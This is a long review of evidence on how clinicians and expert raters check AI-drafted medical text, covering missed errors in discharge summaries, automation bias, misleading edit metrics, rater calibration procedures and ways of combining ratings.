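*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026), a medRxiv preprint released in October, reports a trial in which clinicians signed off real discharge documents. Researchers randomly assigned 153 children leaving a paediatric emergency department to have their documents assembled from standard templates or drafted by an AI model running on the hospital's own computers. The analysis covered 117 children, 58 of whom had AI drafts.

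Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 AI drafts. They missed 4 of the 22 statements that the AI had added without support in the record (18%) and 16 of the 22 abbreviations that it had expanded wrongly (73%). Several errors may have come from the same draft or clinician, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

An invented finding can surprise a clinician who has just examined the child. A wrongly expanded abbreviation is harder to notice because it is usually a real medical term and appears where the clinician expects one. "RA", for example, can stand for "room air", "right atrium" or "rheumatoid arthritis". Some clinicians may also have noticed a wrong expansion but left it because they thought it was harmless.

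A second reviewer may catch fewer of the remaining errors than expected, because some errors are harder to spot than others. Clinicians missed 20 of the 44 errors, or 45%. If every error had been equally hard to spot, a second reviewer with the same overall miss rate would miss about 9 of those 20. Using the trial's miss rates for each type of error, the second reviewer would miss about 12, nearly all of them abbreviations.

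None of the 117 final records for physicians contained a discrepancy that the researchers rated as seriously consequential. This is reassuring about these children's care, but the sample is too small to show that such errors are rare. If 5% of AI-drafted records had serious discrepancies, a sample of 58 would contain none about one time in twenty. At that rate, a hospital producing 10,000 drafts a year would have 500 with serious discrepancies. Families who got AI-drafted documents understood them no better or worse than other families understood theirs.

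### When editing makes a draft worse

Reviewers can remove correct information as well as errors. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025), six emergency physicians in South Korea wrote discharge notes by hand for 50 past cases, then edited AI drafts for the same cases an hour later. Three other physicians scored the handwritten notes, the raw drafts and the edited drafts from one to five without knowing which was which.

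| Quality | Written by hand | Raw AI draft | Edited AI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.03 | 4.34 | 4.23 |
| Correctness | 4.20 | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Conciseness | 4.11 | 3.98 | 4.23 |
| Clinical usefulness | 3.85 | 4.16 | 4.17 |

Editing made the drafts more concise but slightly less complete and less correct. The physicians seem to have cut detail for brevity, which may be sensible for a busy reader, but the lower correctness score is harder to explain as a choice. The edited notes still scored higher than the handwritten ones on all four qualities.

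However, the drop may not be real. Each case had six edited versions but only one AI draft, so the raters saw every draft six times and may have come to recognise it. When Song and colleagues used only the first set that each rater scored for a case, the drafts and edited notes no longer differed significantly in completeness or correctness. This check used a sixth of the data, so it could easily have missed a small difference. The raters also agreed poorly on correctness, with an ICC of 0.39 for the mean of three raters, which implies about 0.18 for a single rater.

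A separate audit of the 50 drafts gives more direct evidence about errors. It found one invention, a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied, which all but the least experienced of the six physicians removed. The audit also found six omissions. In 21 of 36 cases, the physicians had left the same item out of their handwritten notes. Song and colleagues infer that the missing details were of low importance, but busy doctors also forget important things. Comparing an AI draft with a doctor's own note is therefore a poor way to find omissions, since both may lack the same detail.

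### Why reviewers overlook errors

Fluent text gives no outward sign of a mistake. For example, a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care clinics found that AI drafts often missed clinical context. In Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026), computer scientist Sarah Preum summarizes the result as "AI can sound like a doctor but not think like one." It is uncertain whether fluency itself makes reviewers less careful. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers this plausible, because confident prose may suggest more certainty than the model's output deserves, but found no study that had tested it directly.

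Omissions are even harder to catch, because nothing in the note points to them. A clinician can notice that a splint in the note was never applied, but can notice a missing symptom only by remembering it or going back to the source. *For the record* (O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI scribes, concludes that omissions account for most of the errors in AI-generated notes. It cites figures showing that 1.47% of note sentences contained invented content and 3.45% of transcript sentences contained content that the note left out. 44% of the inventions and 16.7% of the omissions could have changed the patient's diagnosis or treatment. Multiplying these figures gives serious inventions in about 0.6% of note sentences and serious omissions in about 0.6% of transcript sentences. Since a transcript is usually much longer than the note made from it, a typical visit would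 produce more serious omissions than serious inventions.

The Stanford pilot illustrates how reviewers can underestimate this problem. Physicians reported omissions in 25% of the summaries, inaccuracies in 20% and invented content in 2%, and the researchers noted that the omissions were "identifiable during physician review". But the researchers knew about the omissions only from the physicians' reports, so every omission they counted was necessarily identifiable, and the 25% doesn't account for any that the physicians overlooked. AI judges also tend to overlook omissions in clinical notes, as the title of *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) suggests.

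Time matters because checking a note against the record takes longer than reading it. The Korean physicians took a median of 32 seconds to finish an edited note, compared with 69.5 seconds to write one by hand. They already knew the cases because they had written them up earlier. In a simulation that O'Kane and colleagues cite, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI scribe's draft. A clinician who spends half a minute on a discharge summary could check that it makes sense but would hardly have time to compare it with the medication chart.

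Direct evidence on time pressure is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with AI advice in pathology, found that time pressure didn't make automation bias more frequent but did seem to make it more severe. The study recorded few cases of automation bias, so it might have missed a change in frequency.

Automation bias, which researchers first described in aviation, differs from the other causes because a reviewer can have all the relevant facts and enough time and still accept the machine's wrong answer. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate. Adding visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect, according to *AI Consilium* (2026). *Black Box Warning* describes an older study in which clinicians accepted a quarter of the automated heart-tracing readings that wrongly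 diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, and some patients received drugs they did not need.

Part of this effect may occur with any wrong advice, whether it comes from a person or an AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but some of it was labelled as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made readers less accurate whichever label it had. If the same is true of drafts, a clinician may be nearly as easy to mislead when signing a junior colleague's summary as when signing an AI's, and telling clinicians to distrust AI would address only part of the problem.

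The same paper reports that automation bias grows as checking becomes more complex. This is a concern at sign-off, where checking a single sentence may mean searching several parts of the record.

Biro and colleagues also suspect that the physicians in their simulation became less attentive because most of the drafts were sound. They tested only one error rate, so their results can't show whether physicians would have caught more errors if the AI had been worse. It is therefore a reasonable guess that vigilance drops, as in the model above, but the size of the drop is unknown.

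### Source links

Software can make checking easier by linking each statement to its source. A clinician could click on "continue metformin" and see the entry in the record it came from. These links should help with invented content, because an invented statement has no source to link to. The Stanford pilot included citations for this reason, and physicians reported invented content in only 2% of summaries. But the pilot had no comparison without citations, so it can't show how much they contributed.

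Links can also make people too trusting. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered 70.8% of medical questions correctly alone and 82.6% with a language model that cited sources. They also judged whether each cited source supported the model's answer, and they behaved very differently depending on that judgement.

| Situation | No supporting source | Supporting source |
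|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, model right: physician switched to the model's answer | 34% | 77% |
| Physician right, model wrong: physician kept the right answer | 92% | 35% |

When physicians had the right answer and the model was wrong, they switched to the model's answer 8% of the time if they saw no supporting source and 65% of the time if they saw one. Showing a source therefore led to 57 more wrong switches per 100 such cases. It also led to 43 more correct switches per 100 cases in which the model was right and the physician was wrong. On these figures, showing a source improves accuracy only if the model is right in more than 57% of disagreements in which either the model or the physician is right.

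This assumes that the sources caused the difference, which the study doesn't establish. Physicians who already found an answer convincing may have been more likely to say that its source supported it. The physicians were also answering questions rather than signing off drafts about their own patients.

A link to a genuine source can still mislead, as the metformin summary shows. The patient was taking metformin when he arrived, so the sentence telling him to continue it could link to his admission medication list. A clinician who followed the link would find metformin there and feel reassured, although the order stopping the drug is elsewhere in the chart. Links help even less with omissions, because missing text can't have a link. Software could instead list the parts of the record that the draft doesn't mention, such as drugs the hospital stopped, but that list might be so long that clinicians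 ignore it too.

### When review removes most errors

Human review can work very well. O'Kane and colleagues cite a study of notes produced by speech recognition, in which human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. About one eighth of the problem remained. Applying this and the other miss rates to the 500 faulty drafts in the model gives very different results:

| What the reviewers checked | Evidence from | Miss rate | Errors remaining from 500 |
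|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answers, all factual errors | Cecil and Freedman | 79% | 395 |
| Discharge drafts, wrong abbreviations | Yesil | 73% | 364 |
| Replies to patients, planted errors | PcMED Project | 67% | 333 |
| Heart tracings, wrong automated diagnoses | *Black Box Warning* | 25% | 125 |
| Discharge drafts, unsupported additions | Yesil | 18% | 91 |
| Notes from speech recognition | O´Kane and colleagues | 12% | 61 |

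The studies defined errors differently, so the exact order means little, but the broad pattern is easier to believe. Reviewers did best when an error clashed with something they could see or already knew. Speech recognition often produces a word that makes no sense in its sentence, or a figure that no specialist would accept. O'Kane and colleagues mention an orthodontic instruction to wear a facemask for at least 16 hours a day, which one system changed to ten minutes. An orthodontist would probably catch that immediately. Language models are trained to write plausible sentences, so their mistakes are less likely to stand out, and reviewers may not catch them as well as they catch errors in dictated notes.

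*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists also resisted most of the AI's wrong advice. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and in 12 readings a pathologist became less accurate by adopting its error. Readings improved with AI more often than they worsened. The pathologists could examine the tissue themselves, so their task was closer to reading a heart tracing than to checking a summary against a chart.

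Even if reviewers miss many of the errors in AI drafts, the drafts may be no worse than notes clinicians write themselves. The 325 errors that get through in the model should be compared with the errors in clinicians' own notes. In the Korean study, the clinicians' notes scored lower than the AI drafts on every quality except conciseness. A hospital can reasonably adopt an AI that writes better notes than its doctors do, but it would be a mistake to rely on sign-off to catch most of the remaining errors.

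### Why edit counts and approval rates do not measure safety

Hospitals and developers rarely know how often their reviewers miss errors, but their software automatically records how often clinicians accept drafts and how much they change them. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. Common measures in these studies included message length and edit distance, which is the number of changes needed to turn the draft into the final text.

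These figures, like the edits and star ratings that Abridge collects, help show whether clinicians like a product, but they are an ambiguous measure of its safety. If clinicians edit 60% of drafts in January and 30% in December, the AI may have improved or the clinicians may have stopped reading closely.

A high edit count doesn't show that reviewers caught the important errors either. In the paediatric trial, clinicians edited 83% of the AI drafts but left most of the wrong abbreviations in place. In Biro's simulation, several physicians improved a reply's wording but sent it without correcting the dangerous error. Rewording a greeting counts as an edit, and so does deleting a correct allergy. Correcting a tenfold overdose may take only one keystroke, so it would add little to a count of changes.

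Approval rates can mislead in the same way. Of Biro's 20 physicians, seven to nine sent each of the four faulty drafts unedited, including the reply about the possible blood clot. A developer who treated unedited drafts as good would count these as successes and might train the next model to write more like them. In the Stanford pilot, physicians used the AI's summary in 57% of discharges. They may have rejected the rest because of errors or style, or because they had already written their own.

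To measure the miss rate, a hospital has to compare the AI's original draft with the version the clinician signed and with the patient's record. The sample must include unedited drafts, where a missed error is most likely to go unnoticed, and it must be large. At an error rate of 5%, an audit of 400 drafts would find only about 20 errors. If clinicians had left 13 of them in place, the hospital would know only that its miss rate was probably between 43% and 82%.

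## Rating forms and calibration procedures

A reviewer who gives a whole answer one score can easily overlook one wrong paragraph. An obvious remedy is a form on which the reviewer judges each sentence separately.

### Whole answers or single sentences

In *LONGQAEVAL*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested this remedy in a randomised study. They later renamed their rating framework CQA-Eval. For each of 100 questions that patients had asked an online clinic, they collected answers from a physician, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. Six physicians with 3 to 15 years' experience rated the 300 answers, with three rating each answer.

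Every physician used both forms. On one, they rated the whole answer on a five-point scale for correctness, relevance to the question, and communication of the risks. On the other, software highlighted up to six randomly chosen sentences, one at a time, and the physician rated each on the same three qualities. Bologna and colleagues alternated the forms and shuffled the questions so that tiredness or practice would not favour either form. At the end, each physician rated six of the early answers again.

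| Quality | Agreement between physicians: whole answer | Agreement between physicians: sentences | Same rating second time: whole answer | Same rating second time: sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 | 97% | 86% |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 | 86% | 64% |
| Communicating risks | 0.24 | 0.43 | 47% | 67% |

The agreement figures are Randolph's kappa, which assumes that raters choosing at random would use each category equally often. Rating single sentences instead of whole answers raised agreement on correctness and roughly halved it on relevance. This is probably because a physician can often check a sentence against medical knowledge without the rest of the answer, but a sentence explaining what a drug does may look irrelevant until the next one warns against taking it.

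For risks, the gain from rating individual sentences depends on how agreement is calculated. Bologna and colleagues also combined the sentence ratings into one verdict per answer, counting an answer as adequate on risks if at least one sentence was. This gave an agreement of 0.27, barely higher than the 0.24 for ratings of whole answers.

The gain in agreement on correctness also can't show that physicians would notice the same wrong sentence. With the sentence form, average correctness scores ranged from 0.93 to 0.99 out of 1, so the physicians seldom objected to a sentence. Randolph's kappa sets chance agreement at one third for three categories, even when nearly all ratings fall in one category. Two raters who called 97% of sentences correct at random would therefore score about 0.91, slightly above the physicians' 0.90.

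The form also changed which answers scored highest. The physicians' answers scored lowest for correctness when raters judged whole answers (0.78, against 0.92 and 0.93 for the two models) and highest when raters judged individual sentences (0.99). Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters judging whole answers marked the physicians' down for being short. Alternatively, the answers may have left something out, which a rater looking at one highlighted sentence cannot record.

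There are too few repeat ratings to draw firm conclusions. Six physicians each rated six answers again, giving 36 repeats per quality, so the 97% means that one rating changed. Still, on correctness, the sentence form seems to have made physicians agree more with one another without making any of them more consistent in their own ratings. It is worrying that physicians rating whole answers repeated their own verdict on risks less than half the time.

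To judge whether an answer covers the risks, a physician has to think of what it should contain, and may think of different things on different days. Bologna and colleagues suggest trying a checklist. One of the patients asked whether the acne drug Accutane would affect a baby. With a checklist for that question, a rater might look for mentions of birth defects, a pregnancy test before treatment and two forms of contraception.

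Rating an answer sentence by sentence took 460 seconds, compared with 239 for rating it as a whole. At those speeds, having six raters each review 130 texts, as Tam and colleagues recommend, would take about 100 hours of clinicians' time instead of 52. The physicians found the sentence form harder work but less frustrating, and they were no more confident in their ratings.

To save time, Bologna and colleagues recommend rating only three sentences per answer, because scores based on three correlated above 0.8 with scores based on six. But the three sentences are among the six, and that overlap alone would produce a correlation of about 0.7 even if the scores of sentences in the same answer were unrelated. Three sentences may be enough to compare the average quality of two models, but they are a poor way to look for rare errors. If one sentence in an eight-sentence answer is dangerous, a rater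 who rates three has a 62.5% chance of not rating it. If three raters each got their own random three, the chance that at least one of them rated it would be 76%, though the raters would then have few sentences in common on which to measure agreement.

Some forms go further and split sentences into single claims. In *VeriFact* (2025), clinicians checked summaries against patients' records and marked each statement as supported, not supported or not addressed. They agreed on 88.5% of single claims and 84.7% of sentences in AI-written summaries, compared with 73.3% of claims and 66.6% of sentences in summaries written by people. Small units therefore seem to suit questions of fact. Raters need the whole text to judge relevance and omissions, so a good form could ask them to rate both single claims and the whole text.

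Detailed instructions don't guarantee that raters will agree. OMNI, a rating form that a panel of 23 specialists helped develop, covers ten qualities with four-point scales and detailed guidance. According to Yesil (2026), in *Clinicians Created a Tool to Grade Medical AI*, 15 clinicians piloted it on 250 items, and pairs of them gave exactly the same score 31% to 53% of the time. Raters choosing at random from four points would match 25% of the time.

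### VERA-MH before and after

Spring Health, an American mental health company, developed VERA-MH to test how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. An AI model plays the user, and clinicians or AI judges rate the conversation on five aspects of safety, such as whether the chatbot noticed the risk and whether it guided the user to human help.

In the first trial of the ratings, reported in Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2025), *VERA-MH Concept Paper*, 15 clinicians rated early conversations after limited training. Two clinicians rating the same conversation differed 57% of the time. Belli and colleagues blamed the training and the unclear wording of the options, and began changing both.

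In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians with 8 to 21 years' experience trained on a new form with 30 specific items. Three of them rated each of 90 conversations, working alone and without knowing which chatbot they were reading. Inter-rater agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.77.

Disagreement between pairs of clinicians fell from 57% to 17% (229 of 1,350 comparisons). Bentley and colleagues report the later figure as 25%, but that is the share of ratings on which the three clinicians were not unanimous, so the improvement was larger than their summary suggests.

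The improvement in agreement is much harder to explain, because the form, the training, the clinicians and the conversations had all changed. *VERA-MH* (2026), a later description of the test, partly attributes it to narrower questions and a set path through them. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, and the preprint *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) acknowledges that this shared workplace may have inflated agreement. It also acknowledges that nobody knows how raters would perform without such intensive training.

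In 63 of the 229 remaining disagreements, one clinician chose "best practice" and the other "high potential for harm". The form makes such opposite ratings likely because the most serious item decides the rating. A chatbot that should ask directly about suicidal thoughts can be rated "best practice" if it asks one clear question and "high potential for harm" if it asks none, so two clinicians who disagree about whether a question was clear can give opposite ratings.

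Four AI judges used the same form. Their alpha with the clinicians' majority verdict ranged from 0.77 to 0.82, similar to or slightly higher than the clinicians' agreement with one another, but a majority of three is steadier than one clinician and so easier to match. Bentley and colleagues made a fairer comparison by adding GPT-4o to the panel as another rater. Alpha was then 0.76, still a good result for the AI. The AI judges did less well on the most serious category, missing between 16 and 24 of the 106 ratings of "high potential for harm" in the clinicians' majority verdicts.

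### A calibration procedure

The training that Bentley and colleagues gave their raters is one version of a procedure that varies from study to study. A full version would have these steps:

| Step | What happens | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Written anchors | Organisers describe an answer that deserves each score | Scores that nobody can define, or that combine two questions |
| Worked examples | Raters study scored texts and the reasons for the scores | Anchors that do not fit real texts |
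| Practice on hard cases | Raters score risky and borderline texts alone | Different readings of the form |
| Discussion | Raters explain the scores on which they differ | Whether the cause is the form, a missed fact or a principle |
| Qualifying test | Raters score reference texts, some with known errors and some sound | Raters who miss too much or raise too many false alarms |
| Independent rating | Raters score the real texts alone, and software locks the scores | How much raters disagree before anyone influences them |
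| Hidden repeats | Some texts come round a second time | Raters who change their minds |
| Planted errors | Some texts contain errors that the organisers know about | Errors that the whole panel misses |
| Drift checks | Organisers compare recent results on repeats and known errors with earlier ones | Standards that have slipped |
| Retraining | Raters who have drifted practise again and retake the test | Whether the problem was fixable |

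In *Safety, accuracy, information quality, readability, and supportive communication of LLM-based chatbots*, a study of advice on mouth ulcers, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) followed the early steps closely. They gave five dental clinicians a manual, worked examples and a separate checklist for each of 30 questions. The clinicians then practised on answers to five questions, chosen because they involved risky mistakes such as false reassurance, incomplete advice about seeing a dentist, and unsupported drug recommendations. Easy cases would have been of little use for practice, since raters agree on them whether or not they understand the form.

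The clinicians scored 150 real answers independently before discussing any of them. Their agreement on whether an answer was safe had a kappa of 0.855. In *Safety, accuracy, empathy, information quality, and readability of publicly accessible LLM-based chatbots*, Zuo, Zuo and colleagues (2026) used similar preparation for answers about head injuries, with a table of the points each answer should contain, and got a kappa of 0.880.

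In *Comparative Evaluation of Large Language Models in Responding to Common Misconceptions* (Gül, Çolak and colleagues, 2026), two gum specialists reviewed sample answers together, then separately scored 420 answers to questions about gum disease. They gave the same accuracy score to 71.4% of the answers and differed by more than a point on only about 3%. Weighted kappa was 0.184.

Other differences between the studies may explain why raters agreed more with checklists and hard cases than with joint review. Nearly all the gum disease answers scored four or five, while scores in the mouth-ulcer study were much more spread out, and a wider spread by itself raises these statistics. Wang and colleagues' raters could also see which chatbot had written each answer, and shared opinions of the chatbots may have helped them to agree. Their ICCs for six measures as different as accuracy and empathy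 all fell between 0.852 and 0.858, which is odd because most studies find that agreement varies a lot from one quality to another.

*Beyond accuracy*, an evaluation of AI advice for women who have recently given birth, has the same problem with high scores. Three experts calibrated before rating, but their reliability was still poor for correctness and safety on standard questions, where most answers scored well. Organisers therefore need to include some bad answers if they want to know whether calibration has worked.

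Gül and colleagues had one useful safeguard, reference answers that a colleague had written beforehand. When they rechecked the lowest-scoring answers, they found some that matched the reference. Two chatbots had correctly answered whether gum disease can improve without treatment but still lost marks. Without the reference answers, the researchers would have known from kappa that the specialists disagreed, but not that the lower marks were undeserved.

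#### Practice and discussion

Discussion is more useful if organisers decide beforehand which disagreements to discuss. In *Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information*, raters reviewed a practice answer whenever they disagreed on whether it was safe, or gave accuracy or empathy scores at least two points apart. A one-point gap on a five-point scale is often noise, and discussing it leaves less time for answers that one rater thought dangerous.

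One round of practice may not be enough to calibrate raters. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test of AI systems that talk to patients, eight clinicians did three rounds. At first they scored too generously, and after feedback they scored too harshly. The organisers then gave them guides and concrete examples, and by the last round only two major disagreements remained.

#### The qualifying test

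Few studies of medical AI text exclude any raters. Soni and Demner-Fushman kept only the medical students who met their criteria in the calibration phase, but agreement among these students was still low. Screening raters therefore does not guarantee a reliable panel.

*ADAPTS* (2026), which compared AI and human ratings of psychiatric interviews, used a stricter procedure, requiring its human raters to reach an ICC of at least 0.8 before data collection began. But an ICC measures agreement, so this kind of test could reject a pharmacist who was the only rater to spot a dangerous dose. A test for safety should use texts whose errors have already been confirmed against the record.

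The test also has to be long enough. A rater who catches only 60% of errors has a 34% chance of passing a test with five faulty texts and a pass mark of four. With 20 faulty texts and a pass mark of 16, that chance falls to 5%, while a rater who catches 90% of errors has a 96% chance of passing.

#### Hidden repeats and planted errors

Once the real rating starts, raters should work alone, and the software can enforce this. *K-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots in high-risk mental health conversations, used a rating platform that required clinicians to complete every relevant item, then locked the record and kept a permanent history of how the panel reached consensus.

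Hidden repeats add little work, but they should be far enough apart that raters have forgotten the first reading. Bologna and colleagues put theirs at the start and end of the study. If a rater's second scores are mostly higher or mostly lower than the first, this suggests that the rater's standard has moved.

Planted errors measure how often raters overlook mistakes. Ten of them can show that a panel has a problem, but can hardly show which member is responsible. If one rater misses 4 of 10, the 95% confidence interval for that rater's true miss rate runs from about 17% to 69%. If six raters together miss 24 of 60, the interval for the panel is roughly 29% to 53%, or somewhat wider because they all saw the same ten errors.

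When errors are planted to test raters, the kind of error matters as much as the number. A misspelt drug name tests whether the rater is reading, and an instruction to continue a drug the hospital has stopped tests whether the rater opens the chart. The best errors to plant are probably the AI's own past mistakes, once somebody has confirmed them. The organisers must also exclude texts with planted errors from the results. An error planted in a text that a clinician is signing off could reach a patient, so a hospital would have to test its clinicians on copies.

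#### Drift

Habit or fatigue can change a rater's standard over weeks of work. The *ADAPTS* raters had calibration sessions and quality checks every week. Bentley and colleagues calculated agreement after every 30 conversations and gave the clinicians general feedback. Alpha was 0.81 for the first 30, 0.78 for the first 60 and 0.77 for all 90. Because the later figures include the earlier conversations, alpha for the second and third sets alone was probably around 0.75.

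That small fall might be drift, but each set of 30 also came from a different chatbot, and some chatbots are harder to rate. Agreement also does not measure drift that all the raters share. If all six clinicians become half a point more lenient by March, they agree as well as they did in January. Organisers can detect this only by having them rate something whose correct score is fixed, such as a repeat from January or a text with a known error.

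When a check fails, every rating since the last successful check is in doubt. Checking often limits how many texts need to be rated again. A panel that checks every 30 texts, for example, has at most 30 to redo. Retraining can overcorrect, so retrained raters should retake the qualifying test before rating those texts again.

### Does training help?

Nobody seems to have run a controlled test of rater training for medical AI text. All the raters in the studies above received training, so there is no untrained group to compare them with.

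In *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour*, Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues (2026) set out to measure how far chatbots make decisions for distressed users instead of helping them to think. Seven reviewers, all on graduate programmes in psychology or related fields, coded a set of AI replies, attended a workshop on their disagreements, and coded independently again. Badawi and colleagues compared both rounds with three experts' codes to calculate how each reviewer's agreement with the experts changed. The reviewers they retained matched the experts on 78.8% of items, with an average kappa of about 0.66. For six of the 20 attributes, neighbouring scores could count as a match.

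Unlike other studies, this one compared reviewers' coding before and after the workshop, but it had no control group that coded twice without the workshop. Some of any improvement could therefore come from practice. The experts who set the correct codes also wrote the training material, so the match rate measures how well reviewers learned the experts' view, not whether that view is right.

*The Patients' Voice in Clostridioides difficile Infection*, which did not involve AI-generated text, describes two physicians who coded patients' own accounts of a bowel infection. After a calibration session, they recoded seven of the accounts and compared their agreement with that in the first round. The lead researcher had to settle 28 disagreements across those seven accounts, which are a very small sample.

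Organisers could test the training without much difficulty by randomly giving half the raters the form alone and the other half the form with full training, then having both groups score the same texts, some with known errors. If the trained raters agreed with each other more but caught no more errors, the training would have made the ratings more consistent without making patients safer.

### Agreement on a shared mistake

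The main objection to calibration is that it can raise agreement without making ratings more accurate. Clinicians who discuss their scores may agree because they have found the right answer, because the senior physician spoke first, or because someone got tired of arguing. Suppose five doctors call a summary safe and a pharmacist calls it dangerous. Before discussion, 10 of the 15 possible pairs of raters agree. If everyone agrees afterwards, the agreement score is the same whether the pharmacist persuaded the doctors or gave up.

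In VERA-MH, one psychologist and two counsellors or therapists rated each conversation. When they split two to one, the psychologist was the dissenter in only 7 of 113 cases, compared with about 38 if each rater had been equally likely to dissent. The clinicians rated alone, so they weren't deferring to one another as they rated. The psychologists may simply have applied the form best, or training and feedback may already have pulled the others towards the psychologists' reading of it. The published figures fit either explanation.

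In *PatientAgentBench*, the organisers compared clinicians' scores with those of a panel of AI judges after each practice round. They later used the clinicians' ratings to check whether those judges could be trusted. The software sensibly hid the AI's scores during rating, but if feedback from the practice rounds moved clinicians' scores towards the AI's, it produced part of the later agreement.

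Locking scores before discussion is the first defence against one rater swaying the others. In Wang and colleagues' study, five raters discussed every disputed answer until they all agreed, which gives a confident clinician many chances to persuade the rest. Because the original scores were kept, anyone can measure agreement before the discussion and see who changed their scores. The kappa of 0.855 was calculated from those original scores, so discussion of the real answers did not affect it. The practice sessions may have raised it, though, and locking scores does not prevent that.

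Organisers can use reference texts to test whether discussion makes raters more accurate. Suppose six raters score ten summaries with known errors, and 24 of their 60 judgments are wrong. They discuss the summaries without learning the answers, then score them again. If 15 of the wrong judgments become right and 4 of the right ones become wrong, 13 errors remain and the discussion has helped. If errors rise to 30 while agreement also rises, the raters have adopted someone's mistake, and organisers can check whose. Having raters write down their reasons before the discussion can reduce this risk.

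This answers the objection for matters of fact, if the reference is right. It is most likely to be right when its makers had more information than the raters, such as the medication chart, rather than just more seniority. Even a careful reference can include a debatable choice. Wang and colleagues' checklists required chatbots to recommend a professional assessment for ulcers that last more than two weeks, although some guidance uses three. If the two-week rule had been wrong, all five dentists on the panel would have made the same mistake, even though they were well calibrated. Wang and colleagues reported the discrepancy and reran the analysis, and only one of the 16 answers that the panel had called unsafe depended on the two-week rule.

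Reference texts can't settle questions of principle. For example, the three psychiatrists still disagreed about whether a chatbot must say that it is an AI after ninety minutes of discussion. Whoever decides such a question should write the decision into the anchors. If raters then agree, they are agreeing about what the rule says, and a psychiatrist can apply it accurately while thinking it is a bad rule.

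## Weighted scoring: combining raters and counting serious errors more

Trained raters still disagree, so the organisers must combine their ratings of each answer into one result. Most take the mean, which counts every rater equally. They can also correct the ratings first, give some raters more weight, or let a single serious error decide the outcome.

### How many raters an average needs

Averaging works because raters' individual quirks partly cancel out. The Spearman-Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910, predicts the reliability of the mean of k raters from the reliability r of one:

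reliability of the mean = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Rearranged, it gives the number of raters needed to reach a target reliability R:

k = R(1 − r) / (r(1 − R))

In the study by Jafari and colleagues, the three psychiatrists had a single-rater ICC of 0.269 when all eight factors were pooled. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts an ICC of 0.52 for the mean of three ratings, which matches the study's figure. Raising the reliability of the mean to 0.75 would take 9 psychiatrists, or 32 for boundaries and disclaimers, where the single-rater ICC was 0.087. At four minutes an answer, 32 psychiatrists would need about 277 hours in total to rate 130 answers.

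A panel size worked out for one AI model may be wrong for another. Jafari and colleagues found that disagreement about boundaries was greater for GPT-5's answers than for any other model's. The right panel size also depends on the purpose of the review. Organisers who only want to know which of two models is better need fewer raters, because averaging over many answers also reduces noise.

The formula assumes that raters' errors are unrelated. Suppose each doctor's score is typically off by one point for reasons particular to that doctor, and by another half a point for a reason they all share, such as not opening the chart. One doctor's total error is then typically 1.1 points, and the mean of nine doctors is typically off by 0.6. Adding more doctors cannot bring the error below 0.5. The reliability figure does not reveal this shared error, because an error that every rater makes looks like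 a real feature of the text.

More raters can't settle a dispute about standards either. A larger panel would only measure more precisely how psychiatrists split over AI disclaimers.

### Correcting for leniency

Many of those 32 psychiatrists would be needed only to average out differences in leniency, which organisers can remove more easily by subtraction. The simplest model treats a score as the sum of the text's quality, the rater's leniency and noise. If everyone rates the same texts, a rater's leniency is their average score minus the panel's average. In the earlier example, a strict doctor gave four answers 2, 2, 3 and 3, and a lenient one gave them 4, 4, 5 and 5. Subtracting each doctor's leniency turns both sets of scores into 3, 3, 4 and 4.

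If raters score different sets of texts, the sets must overlap so that a rater's leniency can be separated from the quality of the texts. Suppose one doctor's scores average 3.2 and another's average 4.0. The second doctor may be more lenient or may have had better texts. If the second doctor scores 0.5 points higher on the texts they both rated, leniency explains about 0.5 of the 0.8-point gap and text quality about 0.3.

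For boundaries, the psychiatrists' averages and the spread of their scores suggest that correcting for leniency would raise the single-rater ICC from 0.087 to roughly 0.3. Seven to nine psychiatrists could then replace 32. But the correction adds about a point to all of psychiatrist C's scores, so the two that C usually gives when a disclaimer is missing becomes a three, which is an average score. If C was right about disclaimers, the correction removes the only valid objection anyone on the panel raised.

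Subtraction also assumes that a point means the same everywhere on the scale, although raters may find it easier to move from two to three than from four to five. The many-facet Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, drops that assumption. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits it to people's and AI models' ratings of summaries. For two neighbouring scores, c and c + 1:

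log(P(c + 1) / P(c)) = quality of the summary − severity of the rater − severity of the dimension − threshold for that step

P is the probability that the rater gives that score, and a "dimension" is one of the qualities they rate. If the right-hand side equals 1, the rater is about 2.7 times as likely to give the higher score as the lower one. A rater whose severity is 1.5 units greater is only about 0.6 times as likely to do so. Because severity has its own term, researchers can compare raters who used the scale differently. *Rating the Raters* (2026) uses a similar model to place AI raters of hate speech on a scale built from human ratings, and finds that all of them flagged content more readily than the median person.

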